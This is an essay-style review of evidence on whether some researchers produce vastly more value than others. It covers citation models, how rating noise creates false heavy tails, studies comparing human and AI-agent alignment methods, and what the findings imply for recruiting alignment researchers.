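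Some evidence suggests that selectors can recognise promising work early. A Canadian programme rated inventions for a small fee, and many went ahead despite a poor rating, so the ratings could be checked against results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% achieved commercial success, compared with none of those with the lowest. This shows that experts could avoid failures, but not that they could tell a modest success from a huge one, because the figures record only whether an invention succeeded.

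Daniel pointed out in the comments that a selection method can do harm if it favours people who are likely to perform at a typical level. In a log-normal distribution with *σ* = 2, a few very large values make the average 7.4 times the median, so selectors who reliably chose median performers would do much worse on average than selectors who drew names at random.

### Luck and lasting ability in science

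Science has some of the best data for separating luck from lasting differences between people, because scientists publish many papers and each is a new attempt. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a model that Sinatra and colleagues published in *Science* in 2016. Most of the model's figures come from physics journals between 1893 and 2010. Sinatra and colleagues kept only the 2,887 scientists who had published at least ten papers over at least 20 years, with no long gaps, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years.

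In the model, the number of citations of a paper is

$$c=Q_i\,p$$

where *Q*<sub>i</sub> is a factor that belongs to scientist *i* and stays the same for a whole career, and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone. The review article *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating *Q* from a scientist's record:

$$Q_i=e^{\langle\log c_{i\alpha}\rangle-\mu_p}$$

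The angle brackets mean an average over all the scientist's papers, and *μ*<sub>p</sub> is the average logarithm of luck, which was 0.92 in physics. So for a physicist, *Q* is the geometric mean of their papers' citation counts divided by *e*<sup>0.92</sup>, which is about 2.5. A physicist with three papers that received 5, 20 and 100 citations has a geometric mean of 21.5 and a *Q* of 8.6. The median *Q* in the sample was about 2.5.

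Sinatra and colleagues assumed that luck, *Q* and the number of papers were all log-normal. The values of *σ* below follow from the top shares that Daniel and Todd report.

| | *σ* | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, for each paper | 0.97 | 8.7% |
| Number of papers in a career | 0.57 | 4.0% |
| Individual factor *Q* | 0.46 | 3.1% |

Luck dominates the fate of any single paper, but it partly averages out over a career. The *reliability* of a scientist's average (the fraction of its variation that reflects real differences and not error) after *n* papers is

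$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_p^2/n}$$

With these figures, it is 18% after one paper, 69% after ten and 92% after fifty. If the model is right, we can learn very little about an author from one famous paper but a good deal from a long record.

Total citations are roughly *Q* multiplied by the number of papers and by average luck. In the fitted values, the number of papers varies more than *Q* does, so how much a scientist publishes would explain more of the difference in total citations than how well each paper does. Daniel and Todd conclude instead that total citations differ between scientists mainly because of *Q*.

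*Q* is better at predicting prizes. When estimated from a scientist's first 6, 10 or 15 years of papers, it identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did, and the number of papers was barely better than chance. But the model uses each paper's citation count ten years after publication, so an estimate based on six years of papers is not available until year 16.

Its other predictions were less accurate. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their *h-index*, the largest number *h* such that *h* of the scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each. For about 40% of scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, the prediction was off by more than two standard deviations. If the model's uncertainty estimates were correct, that should happen only about 5% of the time.

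*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the *Q* model outside science and found results consistent with the original ones. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that the model describes differences between people well but misses changes within a career. People have periods when their work does unusually well, so a scientist's two most cited papers tend to appear closer together than they would if luck were independent for each paper. These periods can begin at any point. A constant *Q* is therefore too simple, although the hot-streak model reproduces the same differences between scientists.

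A more serious challenge to interpreting *Q* is that the pattern Sinatra and colleagues found does not by itself prove that some scientists are more able. Evidence from how misprints spread suggests that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. An older model based on random copying could not explain why some scientists consistently write highly cited papers, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that an upgraded version can.

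Daniel had conceded this in the comments, noting that Sinatra and colleagues had simply chosen a kind of model that includes an individual factor. Anything that helps all of a person's papers, such as working in a large subfield or at a famous university, would also raise *Q*. Daniel argued against a pure snowball effect on the grounds that an early hit should then bring a scientist's later papers more citations, whereas Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend within careers.

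Evidence from before people become scientists avoids some of these problems. A 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaulé followed participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations later in life, which compounds to about 2.4 times as many over 20 points. The relationship was almost as strong among people who had competed in the same year and then earned doctorates at the same university, so attending a better university can't explain most of it. The contest measures something lasting that matters in mathematics, though it may matter less in subjects where solving hard problems quickly is less important.

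These findings may also understate the role of luck, because Sinatra and colleagues studied only scientists who published for 20 years. One commenter guessed that for every academic at the top of a field, at least ten similarly talented people had bad luck with their early papers and did not get far enough to compete. Nobody has counted these people, but the sample would have left them out.

### Whether citations and sales exaggerate

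Several commenters objected that the review's measures make people look more different than they are. An author who spends 25 times as long on the bestseller list as the median author is probably not 25 times as talented. The author and the marketing team may be only slightly better than their competitors, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Citations have a similar problem, because they tend to go to papers that are already well known.

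If the best researcher on a topic gets 1,000 times as many citations as the second-best, a funder should not necessarily pay anything like 1,000 times as much for the best one, because the second-best might have produced nearly the same result. Another commenter gave the example of Usain Bolt, who would have been far less famous if he had run the 100 metres 0.2 seconds slower, although the world would have lost almost nothing. In research, the first team to get a result can receive the same credit whether the next team is five days or five years behind, but its work has much more counterfactual value if the next team is five years behind.

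Daniel accepted that citations and sales can overstate differences in impact, but replied that they can also understate them. A person who starts a new field may enable a great deal of work that never cites them. Some tasks, such as founding an organisation or making progress on a subject that has no established methods, may reward ability more steeply than the ordinary work behind most of the data. There may also be cases where only the best attempt has any effect, such as when a single company has to be persuaded.

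He also thought that people trying to do good should care about outcomes, whatever causes them. If good marketing brings a useful book to a million readers, those readers still benefit. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only talent should count, but it is less convincing when readers would otherwise have bought an equally useful rival book, because the author's sales then measure a transfer from one writer to another. Correcting for this would require an estimate of how good the next-best book was, which sales figures don't provide.

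## Whether heavy tails can be observed in alignment research

Nobody has measured how much alignment researchers differ in the value of their work. People who believe that a few of them account for most of it usually argue by analogy with science:

1. A few scientists have far more impact than most of their colleagues.
2. Alignment research resembles other science.
3. Measures of impact, such as citations, track value.
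4. So a few alignment researchers probably produce most of the value.

Scientific impact is unequal, but not unequal enough to support this conclusion. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of the citations, which is seven times their proportional share but far from a majority.

As in other sciences, any number of developers can use a good alignment method once somebody has published it. Citations of AI safety papers are also concentrated. But the scientists in the best data had published for at least 20 years, while most alignment researchers entered the field within the last ten. Alignment research can also do harm, and a log-normal distribution can't describe contributions with negative value, because negative numbers have no logarithm. A curve that fits citations in physics may therefore not fit value in alignment.

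The premise that citations track value is the weakest. Even if both rank researchers in the same order, value could be much more or much less concentrated than citations. Suppose citations are log-normal and the top 1% of researchers receive 7% of them. If value rises with the square root of citations, the top 1% produce about 3% of the value. If it rises with the square of citations, they produce about 28%.

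The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect inequality in alignment research and almost no information about how much.

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously, states without evidence that the top researchers are "orders of magnitude more productive than the median ones". It makes this claim about AI researchers in general, to argue that winning over a few people could slow AI progress considerably. Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100. If output were log-normal and a researcher at the 99th percentile produced 100 times as much as the median researcher, the top 1% would produce 36% of the total. Among scientists with long careers, someone at the 99th percentile has only 7.5 times the median number of citations.

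The same essay, however, describes working out individual circuits (small mechanisms inside a model) as a relatively low-skill task, limited by the total hours people put in rather than by the hours of top researchers. If that is right, a single figure for the whole field would average over very different kinds of work.

### How rating errors create a tail

Asking well-informed people how valuable each researcher's work has been is the obvious way to replace the analogy with data, but their answers could easily show a heavy tail that does not exist.

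Suppose a judge rates every alignment researcher as a multiple of the median researcher. The true values are log-normal, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, so someone one standard deviation above the median is worth 1.6 times as much as the median. The judge is honest and impartial but makes mistakes, and the logarithms of those mistakes have a standard deviation of 1.5, so a typical rating is wrong by a factor of about 4.5. That is not much worse than the factor of 3.5 implied by Yagudin's four answers in Sempere's experiment.

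If the mistakes are unrelated to the true values, the variances add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{measured}}=\sqrt{0.5^2+1.5^2}\approx1.58$$

| | True values | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 99th percentile compared with the median | 3.2 times | 40 times |
| Share of the top 1% | 3.4% | 23% |

By the judge's ratings, the top 1% of researchers seem to produce 23% of the value, but the best 1% actually produce 3.4%. The judge has also mostly picked the wrong people. The 1% with the highest ratings produce only about 1.5% of the value, not much better than choosing at random.

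The reliability of these ratings is 0.5² / 1.58², or 0.10. To estimate someone's true value, one multiplies the logarithm of the rating by the reliability. For a researcher whom the judge puts at 100 times the median, the calculation is

$$e^{\,0.10\times\ln 100}=e^{0.46}\approx1.6$$

So this researcher is typically worth about 1.6 times as much as the median researcher, and there is a 95% chance the true figure is between 0.6 and 4. In a field of 600, about one person would get a rating that high.

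With errors of this size, the highest rating would typically be about 10,000 times the lowest even if all 600 researchers were equally valuable. One commenter guessed that impact might differ by that factor or more among researchers who all sound excellent. The guess could be right, but people whose judgements are this noisy would have the same impression if it were wrong.

### How a rating scale hides one

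A scale with a maximum has the opposite effect. If true values are log-normal with a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% of researchers hold 37% of the total value. A judge who knows all the true values might give the best 10% of researchers a 5, the next 20% a 4, the middle 40% a 3, the next 20% a 2 and the last 10% a 1. The average score would then be 3, and the top 1% would have 1.7% of the points.

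No other way of assigning the scores could reveal the tail. Even if the top 1% of researchers got a 5 and everyone else got a 1, the top 1% would have only 4.8% of the points. The judge gives the same 5 to a researcher at the 90th percentile, who is worth 13 times the median, and to one at the 99.9th percentile, who is worth nearly 500 times the median.

Researchers have used scales like this to judge alignment research. Baig and colleagues defined a 5 as an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, so a solid project and an idea that starts a new field would both get a 5. Their scale can show whether people agree about which proposal is better, but not how much better it is, because the definitions don't specify how much value an extra point represents.

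### Two raters instead of one

The false tail in the first example has a simple statistical remedy, which is to get two sets of ratings from judges who work independently. If *a* and *b* are the two ratings of a researcher and *v* is the true value, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\log a,\log b)=\operatorname{Var}(\log v)$$

The covariance measures how much the two judges' ratings rise and fall together. Because one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, this shared variation can come only from the true values. In the example, each judge's log ratings have a variance of 2.5, but the covariance is 0.25. The square root of the covariance is 0.5, which is the correct standard deviation, and the log-normal formula then gives the correct top share of 3.4%.

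With this method, the analyst would know roughly how unequal researchers are but have very little idea who is at the top. To find that out, the analyst would have to average the assessments of many judges. Nine independent judges with errors of this size would raise the reliability to 0.5.

Estimating the spread also requires rating many researchers. If both judges rated all 600, the analyst could say with 95% confidence that the top 1% hold between about 2% and 5%, which would rule out the apparent 23%. With only 30 researchers, the range would be 1% to about 10%. But no two people know the work of all 600 well enough to rate it.

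The method fails if the judges are influenced by the same reputations. Suppose both have heard the same researchers praised, and that this accounts for 1.0 of the 2.25 in the variance of each judge's errors. The covariance is then 1.25 instead of 0.25, and the top 1% appear to hold 11% of the total value. The mistake couldn't be detected from the ratings, since agreement about reputation raises the covariance just as agreement about value does. Adding judges wouldn't help, because averaging even a hundred ratings doesn't remove an error they all share. This problem is very hard to avoid in community evaluation, since researchers form their opinions of one another largely from what other researchers think.

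Judges also need to use numbers the same way. In Sempere's experiment, Leech's ratings covered about 2.5 times as many orders of magnitude as Moorhouse's. If one judge's ratings are on the right scale and the other stretches every difference by that factor, the covariance will be 2.5 times too large.

Baig and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by having an AI model write all the proposals, so the judges had no famous author to defer to. But it is impossible to hide the author when rating a person's whole career, and in a small field readers would recognise many papers even without the names.

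A better second measure would be one that reputation can't affect, such as whether a researcher's method works when someone else tries it on a model.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran something close to that test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research, and they used people's ideas for comparison. The 28 people had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. Each had up to eight hours per idea to describe how to train a small model out of one kind of bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues then turned the 30 ideas into code, trained the model three times with each, and measured the results.

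For each test of behaviour, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. An idea's overall score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five tests. If the training clearly damaged the model's general abilities, the idea scored zero, however much safer the model had become.

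Teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same failures and could try one method after another for up to 48 hours. The table gives the figures Chen and colleagues report for the human ideas, before any penalty for lost ability, and the score of the best method the agents found.

| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by human ideas | Gap closed by the best AI method |
|---|---|---|---|
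| Deception | 6 | 51% and 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 2% and 15% | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but damaged ability | 41% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | All zero | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | All zero | 60% |

Two ideas are above 50% and at least nine are at zero, which looks very unequal. But much of the difference is between the failures that the ideas address. Someone who worked on deception may have had an easier problem than someone who worked on social bias.

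Comparing people who worked on the same failure would be fairer, but the printed figures aren't detailed enough to do this. The best of the seven ideas on jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap, and each of the other six could have closed anywhere from zero to 10%. The best idea's share of the total could therefore be anywhere from one seventh to all of it.

The scoring method also creates zeros. Suppose one idea closes 90% of the gap on two tests and does nothing on the third, while another closes 10% on all three. The geometric mean gives the first idea 0% and the second 10%, whereas an ordinary average would give them 60% and 10%. Chen and colleagues had a good reason to use the geometric mean, since they wanted methods that fix the underlying behaviour and not just one test of it. But a zero doesn't mean that an idea was worthless. The score also can't exceed 100%, however much an idea would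 help with stronger models.

The study was also not designed to show how much people differ. Almost everyone contributed a single idea and had no chance to improve it after seeing results, so luck can't be separated from ability. Chen and colleagues let people choose the failure they were most confident about, and a second expert checked every submission and could correct or reject it. This probably made the ideas more alike. The best researchers may also have been missing. Even a random sample of 28 would have only about a one in four chance of including anyone from the top 1%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

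### When the best method is no better than the median

The AI agents' results provide some evidence on whether a high score means high value. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the agents' ranking and separately audited the models trained with them. In the audit, another AI model invented new situations, talked to the trained model for three turns and scored that model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10.

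| Model | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method on deception did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked one. On prompt injection, the median method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. So a ranking by test scores would have exaggerated the advantage of the top methods over ordinary ones, at least if the audit is closer to what matters.

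Measurement error would produce this pattern, since the winner has the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and luck probably raised that score. But Chen and colleagues point out that they audited only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether the benefit really levels off. The audit is also limited because a model that already scores 2.5 can't improve by more than 1.5 points.

The same study suggests that who supplied the starting idea made little difference to where the search ended. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. In another experiment, on jailbreaks, they gave a team of five agents five different human ideas. The team began with a wider range of approaches than other teams, but after about 20 methods its range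 had narrowed to match theirs.

On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method even used the same basic mechanism. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. When agents can find such a method for about $4 an hour, proposing it has little counterfactual value, even if the idea is clever.

Results like these may soon apply to larger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap in an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

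These results cover only problems that already have a test. The score doesn't measure the value of noticing a failure nobody had thought of, building the test, or developing a theory about systems that don't exist yet. Someone whose great contribution was persuading other researchers that deception mattered would have scored no better than anyone else with the same training method. If a few people produce most of the value in alignment through that kind of work, this study would not detect it.

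### Twenty-four experts on AI research problems

*TasteVal*, the test of how efficiently people and AI models choose experiments, would be a good way to measure the spread between people. Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight problems in AI research, including one about training models to withstand hostile prompts. Everyone had the same coding agent and 40 hours of computing on a single chip, so differences in funding, programming skill and fame could have little effect on the results.

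Jaffe and Sherburn report large variance in human performance but don't publish individual scores. One of their graphs pools the eight problems and shows the median human attempt, the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and a line for the best attempt on each problem. The graph gives a rough idea of how far the best attempts were ahead of typical ones, but an average of three attempts per problem is too few to show whether there is a heavy tail.

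The AI models' published scores show that the apparent spread depends strongly on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same attempts both by how little computing a model needed to reach a given result and by how good its final result was. The best human attempts count as 1 on both measures.

| Model | Efficiency with computing | Quality of final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
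| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, efficiency rose about 85-fold and the quality of the result about fivefold. Efficiency rose more because improvements get harder as a project goes on. The best human attempts needed an estimated 7% of the computing, or less than three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours. So the best people were about 14 times as good as o1 in efficiency and about 4.5 times as good in the quality of the final result. Human researchers would probably also look much more unequal in efficiency than in quality, and a funder would have to decide which measure was closer to value.

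Some of the skill may be teachable. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. If a habit like this explains much of the gap between experts, training could narrow the gap.

Besides leaving out the choice of problem, *TasteVal* required little originality. An AI model classified the submissions and found none, human or AI, with a major component that was new to the literature. The test therefore can't show how much people differ in their ability to come up with one.

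### Whether the early founders were good or lucky

Richard Ngo's argument for narrow outreach relies on his impressions of people rather than on scores. He used to doubt that impact was heavy-tailed because he thought the people who worried about AI early had mostly been right by luck. He now thinks they were good. He lists eleven founders who established the field's first institutions and ideas before about 2015, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and says he still has many of his most insightful conversations with people who were there from the start. In his view, people who need a softened message, or need to see that others take the subject seriously, can rarely think clearly about it. He therefore wants to aim outreach at the very best people and make few compromises to attract anyone else.

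Some evidence suggests that the founders weren't merely lucky. One commenter thought that people who took AI risk seriously early were also unusually quick to take COVID seriously, in February 2020. Being right about two different subjects is harder to attribute to chance than being right about one. But the commenter also suggested that these people may be generally pessimistic and predict more disasters than happen.

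Another commenter thought that many early arrivals had influenced one another. About a dozen people who had attended the commenter's college between 2017 and 2020 were working full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. If each had reached the subject by independent reasoning, they should have been spread more evenly. This is weaker evidence about the founders, who came earlier and, the commenter allowed, might have been less influenced by others. Still, the clustering suggests that entering the field early can depend on who a person's friends are.

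Being early also gave the founders advantages unrelated to ability, such as choosing the first questions and having many years to become known. Ngo himself suggests that founders may seem brilliant because they know their own way of thinking better than anyone who learned it later. He also warns that his grouping of people relies on fuzzy intuitions and gossip. His judgement of who is insightful isn't independent of the founders' reputation, since he has spent his career in a field whose standards they helped set.

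Even if his impression is accurate, recruiters still need to know how many leading researchers outreach would add. Suppose that 50 people joined early without any encouragement and 10 of them became leading researchers. Outreach later brought in 1,000 people, of whom another 10 became leading researchers. An early arrival was 20 times as likely to become a leading researcher, and anyone who looked at the leading researchers would notice how many had joined early. But without the outreach, the field would have had only half as many leading researchers.

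Ngo's own career is an awkward case for his policy, because he says he needed a lot of reassurance from others before he got involved. He explains that he was lucky to meet enough outstanding people to improve his thinking, and he doubts that many others could repeat this.

Outreach is also unnecessary for people who would join anyway. One supporter of Ngo's view said that the later arrivals they most respected had all joined without it. If that is typical, trying to attract such people adds little, except perhaps by bringing them in sooner. Narrow outreach makes more sense if excellent people now stay away because the field's public arguments have become too diluted to interest them, as some of Ngo's remarks suggest. That could be true, but nobody has counted the people who stayed away.

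Another commenter agreed that a small number of people make most of the progress and that nobody should dilute the arguments, but still wanted to spread them widely. Finding the best people, in this commenter's view, takes a lot of resources and is error-prone, and some very capable people lack confidence and could be put off by bad explanations. The commenter had run about eight retreats for some 60 people and thought that only two clearly understood the main ideas. Those two could be identified only after the commenter had met all 60, which weakens the support that the low proportion seems to give Ngo.

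### What follows for recruiting

How widely to recruit depends on the size of the differences between people and on how well selectors can predict them. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a programme, that the value of their future work is log-normal with a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the selectors' scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the logarithm of that value. If the scores and the logarithms jointly follow a bell curve, the people selected will on average produce this share of the total:

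$$\Phi(\rho\sigma-z)$$

Here *z* is the selectors' cutoff in standard deviations, which is 1.28 for 100 places and 0.84 for 200.

| Differences between applicants | *σ* | *ρ* | Share from the first 100 places | Added by the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and predictable | 2 | 0.75 | 59% | 16% |
| Large but hard to predict | 2 | 0.1 | 14% | 12% |
| Small | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% | 14% |

Ngo's policy is roughly right when differences are large and predictable. The first 100 people are worth 5.9 times as much as average applicants, so it is worth paying up to 5.9 times as much per recruit to find them. Expanding the programme adds much less. Rejecting strong candidates to save money on selection would be a serious mistake.

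When differences are large but hard to predict, the next 100 places are almost as valuable as the first 100. The programme should admit many people and avoid expensive selection, because it would improve the average recruit by a factor of only 1.4. It should then watch their work closely. If a year of work raises the correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.1 to 0.5, continuing to fund the most promising 30% of recruits keeps about 68% of the value. Funders would also have to be patient, because many cohorts would contain nobody exceptional and would look like failures.

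When recruits differ little in the value they produce, broad recruitment still makes sense, but there is little reason to concentrate funding later, because the same 30% of recruits would produce only about 39% of the value. A programme would do better to spend its money on good supervision and keep most recruits employed.

Possible harm makes broad recruitment less attractive in all three cases. Suppose recruits otherwise do one unit of good on average, but one in 100 also does 50 units of harm, perhaps by making AI more capable. That halves the average value of a recruit, and 150 units of harm would make it negative. Selectors who can't predict who will be excellent may still recognise some people likely to do damage, and rejecting them could be worth more than choosing carefully among the rest.

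A training programme could partly find out which case it is in without knowing anyone's true value. The formula depends only on *ρσ*, which is how much the logarithm of value rises, on average, with each standard deviation of the selectors' score. It is 1.5 in the first row of the table, 0.2 in the second and about 0.4 in the third. Organisers could keep the admission scores, ask different raters a few years later to rate each participant's work as a multiple of the typical participant's, and measure the slope of the logarithms of those ratings against the scores. Random errors in the later ratings would make the result less precise but not exaggerate it. A few hundred participants should be enough to tell 1.5 from 0.2. The later raters would have to judge the work without knowing the admission scores or relying on the same referees, because otherwise the slope would partly reflect whether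 participants had kept their earlier reputations.
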